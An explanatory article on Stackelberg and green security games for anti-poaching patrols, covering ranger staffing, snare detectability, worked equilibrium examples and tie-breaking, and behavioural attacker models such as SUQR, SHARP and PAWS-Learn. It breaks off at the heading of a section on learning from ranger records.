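# Stackelberg security games for protecting wildlife and forests: how defenders model attackers and what the approach assumes

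## The patrol problem and the leader-follower game

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of how to protect many places with few guards. The defender commits to a plan for using its guards, and the attacker learns the plan and then chooses where to strike. Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 16*, traces the idea of a leader and a follower to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in 1934 to analyse competing firms. Researchers call the branch that deals with parks, forests and fisheries green security games. In these games, the defender is a ranger force or park agency, and the attacker is a poacher, illegal logger or illegal fisher.

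The model appeals to patrol planners because poachers watch patrols and have good reason to look for the gaps that any fixed routine leaves. Planners can use the game to calculate how to spread patrols over a park, and how much to randomize them, when poachers will adapt to the patrols.

### Few rangers and hidden snares

Appleton, Courtiol and colleagues (2022), in *Protected area personnel and ranger numbers are insufficient to deliver global expectations*, collected staffing figures from 176 countries and territories and estimated that about 286,000 rangers work in the world's protected areas on land, or one for every 72 square kilometres. Africa is near the average with one per 76, while Latin America and the Caribbean have one per 226. In 2016, a congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature recommended one per 5. The researchers estimate that effective management needs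 only one per 26, but even that would take nearly three times the present workforce. They also count as rangers people who look after visitors or work with nearby communities, so fewer than 286,000 go out on patrol.

Individual studies report sparser ranger coverage. In *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014) cite a 2007 study that found one ranger per 167 square kilometres. They compare this with New York City, which they say has about 28 police officers per square kilometre.

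Rangers look for small wire snares. A hunter makes a loop of brake cable or similar wire, ties it to a strong sapling, and hides it under leaf litter or hangs it just above the ground. He then goes home and comes back when he thinks he has caught something, so rangers who find a snare usually do not find the person who set it. Yang and colleagues add that some villagers near the park tell poachers when a patrol leaves and where it is going.

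O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, measured how many snares a search misses. They marked out 22 one-square-kilometre plots in a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Cambodia. Seven teams hid 115 dummy snares and snare lines made of plastic string, then searched plots where they had not set any themselves. Two teams searched each plot independently, each aiming to walk about two kilometres. A single search found 20% of the snares on average, and the two searches together found 35 of the 115. Conditions favoured detection, because the teams knew there were snares to find and their leaders had tried to recruit local assistants with experience of snaring. The teams also found eight real single snares, each noticed by only one of the two teams that searched the plot.

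*Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability* estimates that searching for another half hour or another kilometre improves detection by only roughly 10%. In a similar experiment in South Africa, researchers from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR found that most of their fake snares went undetected throughout the experiment.

All this makes poaching fairly safe. *Why poachers persist in hunting bushmeat even though it's dangerous*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who worked with poachers in western Tanzania, reports that the benefits of poaching were considerable and the drawbacks negligible. A park agency cannot change that by patrolling everywhere, so it can only choose where to patrol and how predictable to make its patrols.

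### From airports to parks

Security games were used to protect transport before they were used to protect wildlife and forests. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*, date the first deployment to August 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshals Service followed in October 2009 with IRIS, which assigns marshals to flights. The US Coast Guard then used PROTECT to schedule its boats in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. Each agency had too few resources to guard everything, and its human schedulers tended to fall into patterns.

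A terrorist attack on an airport ends the game, whereas poachers strike a park repeatedly, many of them in the same month, and the defender re-plans as reports come in. The stakes of each attempt are lower, so An and Tambe expect poachers to plan less carefully and watch less closely than terrorists would. The animals being protected also move. The defender's one advantage is that frequent crime produces plenty of data. For these reasons, a green security game is a repeated game with many attackers, though each round is still built on the airport game.

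Yang and colleagues applied the model to poaching in PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which they designed for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They divided the park into cells of one square kilometre and treated placing a snare in a cell as an attack on it. An uncaught poacher's gain depends mainly on the density of animals in the cell and is smaller if the cell is far away. The same density determines the rangers' loss. A poacher who runs into a patrol receives a fixed penalty, which represents a fine, plus a further penalty that grows with the distance he has travelled. The rangers receive the same reward for a catch in any cell. These payoffs are modelling choices based on what criminologists and park staff know. The distance term, for instance, is based partly on a survey that found markedly fewer snares beyond four kilometres from the international border.

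### The game, step by step

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives the definition that most later work shares. The attacker picks one target from a set. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if it is attacked while guarded and one for each side if it is attacked while unguarded. The only restriction is that guarding a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, a poacher may highly value an animal that the park has in abundance, or fear a fine that brings the park nothing.

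The defender has a limited number of patrols, and each can follow one of a list of feasible schedules. A schedule may cover a single target or, like a patrol route, several. A pure strategy assigns each patrol to a schedule, which is in effect a roster for one day. A mixed strategy gives each possible roster a probability, and the defender uses these probabilities to draw a roster at random each day.

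The number of possible rosters grows quickly as each patrol gains options. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) describes an anti-poaching game with ten targets and two patrols. If a patrol can visit only one target on each trip, it has 13 options, counting the bases it can start from, and the two patrols together have 13 × 13 = 169. If a patrol can visit several targets on each trip, it has 52 options, and the two together have 2,704.

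Working with coverage makes the problem manageable. A target's coverage is the probability that some patrol protects it, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the rosters that include it. In a small example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one roster covers targets 1 and 2, another covers targets 2 and 3, and the defender uses each half the time. The coverage is then one half for target 1, one for target 2 and one half for target 3. Since the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a patrol covers it, both sides can calculate their expected payoffs from these three numbers alone. In the ten-target game, ten coverages replace 2,704 probabilities, although the defender must also track the cost of each route. Some lists of coverages are not achievable, because a patrol that takes a route covers every target on it.

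The expected utilities follow directly. For any target:

- attacker's expected utility = coverage × (payoff if caught) + (1 − coverage) × (payoff if not caught)
- defender's expected utility = coverage × (payoff if it stops the attack) + (1 − coverage) × (payoff if the attack succeeds)

An attacker plays a best response when he knows the coverage and strikes the target with the highest expected utility for himself. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a plan for the defender and a rule for how the attacker responds to each possible plan, which together meet three conditions. First, given the rule, no other plan would leave the defender better off. Second, the rule prescribes a best response to every plan, including those the defender does not choose. Third, when several targets tie for best, the attacker strikes the one that is best for the defender, though this condition is often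 only a technicality.

Researchers still commonly use this definition. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses Lobéké National Park in Cameroon as a test case, with 23 possible patrol schedules and 23 targets based on recorded elephant movements. Its poacher follows a softened version of the best response, choosing better targets more often but not always choosing the best one.

### Why commit, and why randomise

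A defender can gain by letting the other side see its plan, as Kroer shows with an inspection game. An inspector decides whether to inspect, and another player decides whether to cheat. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting an honest player, 10 if cheating goes undetected, and 6 if an inspection exposes it. The other player gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 9 if caught, and gets 0 for being honest.

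If both sides decide at the same moment, the only equilibrium has the inspector inspecting one time in ten and the other side cheating one time in five, and the inspector loses 2 points on average. The other side cannot stay honest indefinitely, because an inspector who met only honest people would stop inspecting to save the cost. If the inspector instead commits in advance to inspecting one time in ten, cheating yields 0 on average, no better than honesty, and if the other side stays honest, the inspector loses only a tenth of a point. The inspection rate is the same in both versions, but in the second the inspector cannot abandon it, and the other side knows that.

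In the same example, an inspector who had to commit to a fixed rule would inspect every time and lose 1, because committing never to inspect would mean losing 10. Inspecting at random deters just as well and reduces the average loss to 0.1.

In every game of this kind, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can always commit to the mixed strategy it would have played in the simultaneous game, and the follower then chooses the best response that the leader likes most. The guarantee needs mixed strategies, since a player who must commit to a fixed move in rock-paper-scissors loses every round.

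A park agency commits to a mixed strategy by using it long enough for poachers to notice. Yang and colleagues assume that rangers keep the same strategy for a period such as a month, and that a new round begins when they change it.

### One patrol and two cells

In the simplest version of the patrol problem, one patrol can protect only one of two cells, A or B, and A is the richer hunting ground.

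| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Poacher, not caught | 6 | 2 |
| Poacher, caught | −2 | −2 |
| Defender, attack succeeds | −6 | −2 |
| Defender, attack stopped | 0 | 0 |

Let c be the coverage of A, so that B has coverage 1 − c. The poacher expects −2c + 6(1 − c) = 6 − 8c in A and −2(1 − c) + 2c = 4c − 2 in B. The defender expects −6(1 − c) if he goes to A and −2c if he goes to B.

Splitting the patrol's time equally between A and B is worse for the defender than guarding A every day. With an equal split (c = 1/2), the poacher expects 2 in A and 0 in B, so he goes to A and the defender loses 3. If the patrol guards A every day, the poacher goes to B, meets nobody, and the defender loses 2.

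We can find the best plan by comparing the defender's best result when the poacher goes to A with her best result when he goes to B. He is willing to go to A when 6 − 8c ≥ 4c − 2, or c ≤ 2/3. The defender then does best at c = 2/3, where she loses 2. He is willing to go to B when c ≥ 2/3. The defender then wants c as low as possible, so she again chooses 2/3, but loses only 4/3. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, she therefore covers A two days in three. The poacher expects a payoff of 2/3 in either cell, and under the tie-breaking rule he goes to B.

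Committing first helps the defender here too. If the poacher and the defender chose simultaneously, the defender would still cover A two thirds of the time, but the poacher would go to A one time in four and the defender would lose 3/2 instead of 4/3. The coverage is the same because, as Korzhyk and colleagues prove, the leader's plan is also an equilibrium plan for the simultaneous game whenever a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. A defender who is unsure whether poachers are watching can then use the same plan either way.

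### How much hangs on a tie

The figure of −4/3 holds only if the poacher, who is indifferent between the cells, breaks the tie in the defender's favour. If he picks A, the defender loses 2, which is no better than guarding A every day.

The usual reply is that the defender can break the tie itself. Korzhyk and colleagues say that favourable tie-breaking is there merely to make the optimal solution well defined, since a slight change of plan will generally make the attacker strictly prefer the right target. In the two-cell game this works:

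| Coverage of A | Poacher expects in A | Poacher expects in B | He picks | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | A | −2.04 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | either | −1.33 or −2 |
| 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | B | −1.34 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | B | −1.40 |

Moving from the optimum of 2/3 to 0.67 loses the defender less than a hundredth of a point, but an equally small step below 2/3 loses about 0.7. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) identifies this jump as the reason a slight change in the attacker's parameters can greatly reduce the defender's payoff when a plan relies on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favour.

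Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that the two-cell game is typical. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off, and they call the largest such loss the gap. In the two-cell game the gap is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. Their main theorem fixes the follower's payoffs and draws the leader's at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one there is then a single optimal commitment, and it is either pure (no randomising) or mixed and unstable. An optimal plan that randomises therefore almost always depends on the follower breaking a tie in the leader's favour. If the follower's payoffs are random as well, a pure optimum is also stable with probability one.

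This happens because the plans to which a given response is best form a region, and the leader's payoff is linear within each region, so its maximum there lies at a corner. Regions meet at any corner that is not a pure strategy, so the follower has at least two best responses there. The commitment is stable only if the leader values those responses exactly equally, which almost never happens with random payoffs. A further theorem shows that tiny gaps are rare. When the leader's payoffs range from −W to W, the chance of a mixed optimum with a gap no bigger than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W.

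This does not apply to zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because every such equilibrium is stable there. For example, if the defender in the two-cell game earned 2 for each catch, it would lose 2/3 whichever cell the poacher chose. The theorem also assumes that every entry in the payoff table is drawn separately. That fits the two-cell game, but with more cells the entries repeat, because the defender loses the same amount when an animal is poached in A wherever else the patrol was that day. Bulinski and colleagues do not dispute an older result that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the full value by committing to a nearby strategy, but they warn against going too close. At 0.67 the poacher prefers B by only 0.04, so a small misjudgement sends him to A. At 0.70 he prefers B by 0.40, and the defender loses 0.07, which seems a small loss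 for the wider margin.

However, the defender can't always make this small adjustment. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, point out that ties are routine in security games because an efficient plan puts no more coverage on a target than necessary. Whether the defender can break them depends on the schedules. In one of their examples, a single patrol can cover either cells 1, 2 and 3 together or cell 4 alone. In cells 1 to 4 respectively, the attacker gains 1, 2, 3 and 4 if he succeeds and loses 1, 2, 3 and 8 if he fails. The defender would much prefer that he attack cell 2, where the defender gains 100 by stopping him and loses nothing by missing him.

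If the patrol splits its time equally, cells 1, 2 and 3 are each worth exactly 0 to the attacker. Favourable tie-breaking sends him to cell 2, and on paper the defender expects 50. But if the patrol takes the three-cell route a little more often, cell 1 becomes the attacker's least bad option, and if it goes a little less often, cell 3 becomes the most tempting. No plan makes cell 2 strictly best. Near the equal split the defender can really secure about 0, and the most it can secure with any plan is about 8.8, by taking the route nine times in fourteen and drawing the attacker to cell 4. (The attacker expects a small loss even there. The basic game does not let him stay at home.)

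Guo and colleagues then generated random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. Depending on the setting, the equilibrium overstated the payoff the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of the games, and a different plan would have secured more in 4% to 14% of them. The payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which probably coincide more often than payoffs in a real park would. Still, patrol routes are just the sort of constraint that causes the problem. The problem largely goes away if a patrol can skip any target on its route, but a ranger team can hardly walk through a cell without protecting it.

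Favourable tie-breaking also assumes a single defender. If two agencies patrol neighbouring areas under separate plans, a tie between their areas cannot be broken in favour of both. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) shows that each agency may then do nothing because it believes the attacker will choose the other's area.

### What the solution took for granted

The two-cell answer used five assumptions, and each is easy to test against the numbers.

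The defender in this example knew the poacher's payoffs, but Korzhyk and colleagues call such knowledge "at best an approximation of the truth". If success in A is worth 7 to the poacher rather than 6, he goes to A at a coverage of 0.67, and the defender loses 1.98 instead of 1.34. A coverage of 0.70 would still have kept him in B.

This example assumes the poacher knows that the patrol favours A two days in three, though not where it will be on a given day. A poacher who has never watched a patrol and heads for the richer cell will attack A regardless of the defender's plan. Yang and colleagues also assumed that poachers had perfect knowledge of the coverage, and left the effect of limited observation for later work.

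The attacker also maximised exactly, so at 0.67 he acted on a difference of 0.04 between the two cells. If he had effectively chosen either cell with equal probability, the defender would lose 1.66 on average.

Earlier security games modeled a single attacker who struck once. A park has many poachers with different needs and habits, and they may talk to each other. PAWS allows for these differences but assumes that each poacher decides independently.

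Finally, the game assumed that the patrol carried out the plan as written and that being in the right cell was enough to stop the attack. In the Cambodian experiment, where plots were the same size as a PAWS cell, a search found one snare in five. If a patrol in the right cell foils the poacher one time in five and, generously, he incurs the full penalty each time, he expects 4.4 in A even when it is patrolled every day, against at most 2 in B. He therefore always chooses A, so randomising no longer helps the defender, whose best plan is to guard A every day and lose 4.8.

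## How poachers choose where to strike

Covering cell A slightly more than two days in three keeps a perfect maximiser out of it, but only because he acts on even a tiny difference between the cells. The first security-game programs assumed that kind of attacker. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out that ARMOR and IRIS both made this assumption, and warn that real people's limits could make the programs less effective. Researchers therefore turned to models that give each target a probability of attack.

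### From best response to a weighted sum

A perfectly rational attacker always attacks the target with the highest expected utility, U. U depends on the coverage, his reward (the payoff if no patrol catches him) and his penalty (the negative payoff if one does).

Quantal response, a model that security-game researchers borrowed from economics, keeps the expected utilities but lets him make mistakes:

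- probability of attacking target t = exp(λU for t) ÷ the sum of exp(λU) over all targets

λ measures how closely the poacher follows his own interest. At λ = 0 he picks targets at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always picking the one that is best for him. He makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With λ = 0.77 and two targets, he picks the better one 68% of the time if it is worth 1 point more to him and 98% of the time if it is worth 5 points more.

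Under this model, a poacher who is indifferent between two cells goes to each half the time, whatever the value of λ. In the two-cell game this happens at a coverage of exactly two thirds, and the defender loses 1.67 rather than the 1.33 expected in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove a general version for decoys in computer networks. They show that if a plan leaves targets tied, the defender earns the average payoff over those targets, not the best of them, however large λ becomes. They also found that a moderately confused attacker did the most damage in their networks. The same is true in the two-cell game, where the defender's best plan loses 1 against a random poacher, about 1.5 at λ = 1, and only slightly more than 1.33 against a nearly perfect poacher.

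Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the formula and replaced the expected utility inside it. Their model, subjective utility quantal response or SUQR, gives each target a score:

- score S = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty
- probability of attacking target t = exp(S for t) ÷ the sum of exp(S) over all targets

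The model has no separate λ, because multiplying all three weights by the same number has the same effect as changing λ. A negative w₁ means patrols deter the attacker, and a positive w₂ means a richer target attracts him. A positive w₃ means a harsher penalty deters him, because the penalty is a negative number.

Nguyen and colleagues first estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, with payoffs between −10 and 10. With these weights, an extra ten percentage points of coverage cuts the odds of an attack on a target by about 63%. One more point of reward raises the odds by 45%, and a penalty one point milder raises them by 16%. About 2.7 extra points of reward offset ten extra percentage points of coverage.

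SUQR's weighted sum is a strange substitute for expected utility. In an expected utility calculation, the effect of coverage depends on the stakes. Ten more points of coverage lower the value of cell A, where the poacher stands to gain 6 or lose 2, by 0.8, and that of cell B by 0.4. In SUQR they lower both scores by the same amount. A heavy penalty also lowers a cell's SUQR score even if nobody ever patrols there. Nguyen and colleagues call the form "unconventional at first glance" and defend it mainly on the grounds that it predicts better. They suggest that people choosing between targets may follow simple rules of thumb, and cite older psychological work in which plain sums of a few features predicted well while complicated models fitted noise. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, trace the idea to the lens model in psychology, in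 which people judge something by adding up the cues they can see.

### The two-cell game again

Give the poacher in the two-cell game a weight of −4 on coverage and 0.5 on both reward and penalty. With coverage c in A and 1 − c in B, the scores are:

- A: −4c + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 − 4c
- B: −4(1 − c) + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4c − 4

The penalty is the same in both cells and cancels out, so A's score exceeds B's by 6 − 8c. The poacher therefore chooses A with probability q = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(6 − 8c))). The defender's expected payoff is the sum of her losses in the two cells, weighted by the poacher's probability of choosing each, or −6(1 − c)q − 2c(1 − q).

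At c = 2/3 the scores differ by 0.67 and q is 0.66. The defender expects 0.66 × (−2) + 0.34 × (−1.33), or about −1.77. Other coverages give:

| Coverage of A | A's score minus B's | Chance he picks A | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 66% | −1.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 60% | −1.64 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | −1.50 |
| 0.815 | −0.52 | 37% | −1.44 |
| 0.90 | −1.20 | 23% | −1.52 |

More coverage of A gradually shifts the poacher towards B and reduces the harm from his remaining visits to A, but it also leaves B more exposed. The defender does best with a coverage of about 0.815, slightly more than four days in five. A coverage of 0.80 or 0.83 lowers the defender's payoff by less than a hundredth of a point, whereas the payoff dropped sharply at two thirds in the earlier case.

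At 0.75, the defender loses 1.5 whichever cell the poacher attacks. This is her maximin plan, the one with the best worst case, and it needs no model of the poacher. In this game, knowing his weights exactly improves on that plan by only 0.06, while wrongly assuming he is a perfect maximiser makes her result 0.27 worse.

### Guards and treasures

To test SUQR, Nguyen and colleagues used an online game called "The guards and treasures". Three guards protect eight targets, modeled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. The player sees each target's chance of being guarded and both sides' payoffs, then picks one target to attack. The study drew 547 people, who played 11,102 games. Most were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They earned a dollar plus a bonus based on their results, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the obvious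 answer in two trivial games.

The researchers estimated the weights from 33 players in ten games, then used them to predict choices under 100 other sets of payoffs. For each set, they tested statistically whether the players' choices were consistent with the predicted probabilities. SUQR passed on 51% of the sets and ordinary quantal response on 8%. Quantal response used a λ of 0.76 from an earlier study, but estimating λ from the new data gave 0.77, so the older value doesn't explain the gap. Adding the defender's payoffs to SUQR's score lowered its pass rate to 44%.

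Better predictions led to better defence. The main rival, MATCH, does not model the attacker's choices, but limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from his best response. Over 22 sets of payoffs, the SUQR plan did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one. The researchers had picked sets on which the programs' plans differed, so the difference would probably be smaller on randomly chosen sets. When they gave MATCH the SUQR score and tuned it with the SUQR model, SUQR's lead shrank to five sets to three.

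The researchers also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts chose more carefully than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but they were far from perfect. The SUQR plan did better against them than a plan designed for perfectly rational attackers on all 22 sets, significantly so on 19. It did better than MATCH on six sets and worse on three.

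In a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards, the old weights gave eight significant wins over MATCH and three losses. Re-estimating the weights from the larger game (−15.29, 0.53 and 0.34) improved this to eleven wins and one loss. The order of importance stayed the same, but the weight on coverage grew by half when the number of targets tripled.

### Playing again after a success or a failure

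Each of those games involved a single choice, whereas a poacher comes back and remembers what happened. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reported experiments in which the same people played over several weeks. Players read a story about the hardships of a poacher's life, then placed a snare for a hippopotamus on a map of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger on any given day. Colours from green to red showed how heavily the rangers covered each cell. A cell's reward depended on its animals and fell with distance from the player's starting point.

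Each experiment had five rounds. The defender used a maximin plan in the first round. After each round, the researchers re-estimated their model of the players, computed a new plan and invited the same people back. Between 42 and 49 people started each experiment, and on average 38 finished all five rounds. Reminders and a completion bonus helped keep people in the experiment. The average player earned $7.60.

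Plain SUQR failed immediately because its linear coverage term could not reproduce how players chose cells. They avoided the most heavily covered cells and spread their attacks over those with moderate to very low coverage. Yet the estimated weight on coverage was positive in every experiment (2.88 for 48 players in one first round), which wrongly implied that patrols attracted poachers. Kar and colleagues prove that against an attacker with a positive weight, the defender's best plan does not randomise. In this game, that plan would leave 16 of the 25 cells permanently unguarded.

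The researchers solved this by replacing the coverage p in the score with a perceived coverage:

- f(p) = δpᵞ ÷ (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

Here δ raises or lowers the curve and γ bends it. When γ is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, meaning people treat low probabilities as lower than they are and high ones as higher. With the values from one first round, δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, 70% coverage counts as 82%, 25% as 17% and 10% as 3%. Once the model included this curve, the weight on coverage turned negative, as it should be.

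Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, holds the opposite view, that people exaggerate small probabilities. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, which compares models in an urban-crime game, also contradicts prospect theory on how people weigh probabilities. If poachers do underestimate small chances of meeting a patrol, thinly spread patrols deter them even less than would be expected from the number of patrols, and most parks have few rangers.

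Players also learned from experience. Of those who had succeeded in one round, 75% chose a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. The researchers' new model, SHARP, accounts for this. For each type of cell, it subtracts failed attacks from successful ones, divides by the total number of attacks, and averages the result over past rounds. If the record is good, SHARP reduces the weights on coverage and distance and increases those on animals and penalty. In one example, a cell where every attack had succeeded became about three times as attractive. The adjustment is weak after the first round, when the defender has seen players respond to few combinations of coverage and animals, and grows with more data.

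(The individual weights are hard to read as motives. SHARP's weight on the penalty came out negative, which taken literally means that a harsher penalty attracts poachers.)

In the second round, every model except SHARP did significantly worse than the maximin plan it had replaced. When the animals lived near the edges of the park, the defender averaged −5.26 with SUQR, even with the perceived-coverage curve, compared with −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. SUQR beat maximin from the third round on when the animals lived near the centre, and from the fourth when they lived near the edges. But its total over all rounds passed maximin's only in the fifth round with the central layout, and never did with the edge layout. A round in a park lasts weeks or months, so poachers could kill many animals in a single round that bad. SHARP did better than the other models throughout, although its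 advantage over maximin in the second round was small.

*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), an extended version of the study, reports that SHARP also outperformed the other models with wildlife security experts at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia. It also reports that a utility closer to prospect theory, in which perceived probabilities multiply the payoffs, gave the same S-shaped curve but predicted less accurately than the weighted sum.

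### A population of poachers

A single set of weights describes an average poacher and may not fit any individual one. For PAWS, Yang and colleagues used data from the guards-and-treasures experiments, in which about 760 people had each played 25 to 30 games, to estimate separate weights for each person. This raised the average log-likelihood of a choice by 0.53, which makes the observed choice 1.7 times as probable under the model. On games held back from the estimation, the typical probability the model assigned to the target a player chose rose from 19% to 32%.

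The individual weights roughly followed a normal distribution, so PAWS models a population of poachers as a normal distribution over the three weights. The rangers choose the plan with the best expected result over that distribution.

The normal distribution is convenient, but it gives some poachers a positive coverage weight, which means they prefer cells with more patrols. In later simulations of poachers by Fang, Stone and Tambe, the weight has a mean of −17.81 and a standard deviation of about 14.5, so it is positive for roughly one simulated poacher in nine.

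Rangers can't collect data from each poacher over 25 games. They mostly find anonymous snares, which show where somebody attacked but not who. Occasionally they catch a poacher and get him to say where he set his snares. PAWS-Learn, the learning part of PAWS, uses both kinds of evidence. It first estimates each captured poacher's weights from the cells he confesses to and the coverage at the time, then fits a normal distribution to these estimates to describe how poachers differ. It draws a large sample of possible poachers from this distribution and adjusts how common each one is, within limits, until the predicted spread of attacks over the park matches the anonymous snares as closely as possible.

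Yang and colleagues assume that a captured poacher confesses his entire crime history. But he has reason to hide some of his crimes, and even if he is honest, he may forget where he put his snares several months ago. If he admits only to the snares the rangers have already found, his confession will overstate his preference for patrolled cells. PAWS-Learn also assumes that the snares rangers find are spread roughly like the ones they miss.

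Captured poachers may also not be typical, because those who worry least about patrols run into them most. Suppose half the poachers in the two-cell game have a coverage weight of −4 and half have −8, and the defender covers A two thirds of the time. The less cautious half, with a weight of −4, then makes up 55% of those who meet a patrol. This bias is small, but more arrests don't remove it.

The published tests of PAWS-Learn were simulations, so they did not check these assumptions. Each round included 50 anonymous crimes and three poachers captured at random, all of whom chose according to SUQR and told the truth. By combining both kinds of data, PAWS-Learn approached the best possible plan faster than methods that used only one, including on a simulated 64-square-kilometre part of Queen Elizabeth National Park.

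### One snare is not enough to know a poacher

*When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) shows why it doesn't work to leave out the confessions and estimate a separate set of weights from each anonymous snare, as if a different poacher had placed each one.

In their example, two targets offer the attacker the same payoffs, but one has slightly more coverage, say 55% against 45%. The attacker puts a weight of −1 on coverage and ignores everything else, so he only slightly prefers the less covered target and attacks the other 47.5% of the time. Suppose we see him attack the more heavily covered target once. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the weight that makes this choice most probable. A weight of 0 gives it a probability of 50%, a weight of 50 gives it 99.3%, and larger weights bring it closer to 100%. The estimate therefore goes to plus infinity, which describes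 an attacker who always chooses the more heavily covered target. If he had attacked the other target, the estimate would have gone to minus infinity. When each attacker's weight is estimated from one attack, a nearly indifferent population therefore looks like two groups with extreme and opposite preferences, and the defender plans against both.

Fang and colleagues use Bayesian updating instead. The defender starts with a list of possible weights, assigns a probability to each, and updates those probabilities after every attack. Suppose the only possible weights are −1 and −20, each with a probability of 50%. An attack on the more heavily covered target has a probability of 47.5% if the weight is −1 and 11.9% if it is −20, so after seeing one the defender puts 80% on −1 and 20% on −20. An attack on the other target would have lowered the probability of −1 to 37%.

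The method does this separately for every attack, averages the results and uses the average as the starting point for the next round. Averaging is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would have to consider every way of matching anonymous snares to poachers. In simulations with 100 attackers and ten targets, the method did much better than maximum likelihood and nearly as well as knowing each attacker's weights, even when the defender's starting beliefs were somewhat wrong. But the defender still needs a source for those beliefs, and they largely determine the result when there are few snares.

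This may also explain a surprising result in the SHARP experiments. A version of the PAWS model that estimated separate weights from each attack did worst of all the models on both layouts where Kar and colleagues tested it.

### Learning from a change of patrol

More data of the same kind may not help either. Suppose the defender covers A two thirds of the time every month and finds that 66% of attacks happen there. A poacher with weights of −4 on coverage and 0.5 on reward would produce that figure, but so would one with weights of −1 and 0.25. If the defender concludes she faces the second poacher, her best plan is to guard A every day and lose 1. But that plan loses 1.76 against the first poacher. She could tell the two apart with a few months of data at a different level of coverage, but not with a thousand more months at two thirds.

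*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* proves that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed patrol policy lets a leader learn enough about what the follower values to plan well. Its method therefore chooses each new policy partly for what the follower's response will reveal. After every observed choice, the method updates its estimate of the follower's values and picks the policy expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. After an initial exploratory phase, the shortfall from the best plan shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. No method can improve on that rate by more than minor factors. De Nittis and Trovò describe an older method that needs only three different defender plans, provided the defender uses each for long enough and the attacker does not adapt.

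In a simulated anti-poaching game, choosing policies this way did about as well as the alternatives or better, with up to 1,600 observed poacher choices in one test. The method's assumptions would be hard to meet in a real park. The defender must see every choice poachers make and know how rational they are and which features they care about. Poachers must also have noticed the current policy already, but real ones may still be reacting to last month's patrols. Experimenting also means deliberately patrolling less well for a while, which is harder to accept in a park with few rhinos left than in a simulation.

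### Can online players stand in for poachers?

Almost all the evidence for these models comes from people who were not poaching. The case for studying such people is mainly practical, since an experimenter can set the coverage and see every choice, including those that no patrol would have discovered. The pattern also carries over between different groups. The Israeli experts had weights of −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35, in the same order of importance as the online workers' weights, and the plan built on the workers' weights worked reasonably well against the experts. Poachers deciding among waterholes probably have something in common with these participants, who also chose imperfectly among a few options with money at stake.

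But online players see exact coverage, rewards and penalties on the screen, while a poacher has to piece these together from tracks, gossip and previous trips. A player who is caught loses part of a small bonus, but a poacher may lose his freedom. The games also leave out the option of staying at home, which may mean that a poacher's family goes without meat. The experts don't have a poacher's experience either, because they work in protection. What rangers in Sumatra think a poacher would do is useful evidence, but it is still a guess.

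The weights also transfer poorly from one game to another. The weight on coverage went from −9.85 to −15.29 when the game grew from 8 targets to 24, and a park has hundreds or thousands of cells. When Kar and colleagues moved from the airport game to the poaching map, the same formula gave a weight with the wrong sign. Both groups of players came from Mechanical Turk, so the design of the game was enough to cause this, without any difference between online workers and poachers. *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Green Security* criticizes SUQR more directly as a description of poachers, saying that "this model is not justified with real-world data".

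The laboratory results make it hard to assume that attackers always maximise their expected payoff, since even intelligence officers who had all the numbers did not do so. The results are much weaker evidence for any particular set of weights in a park where nobody has estimated them, so models such as CAPTURE and INTERCEPT start from ranger records.

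## Learning attacker behaviour from ranger records

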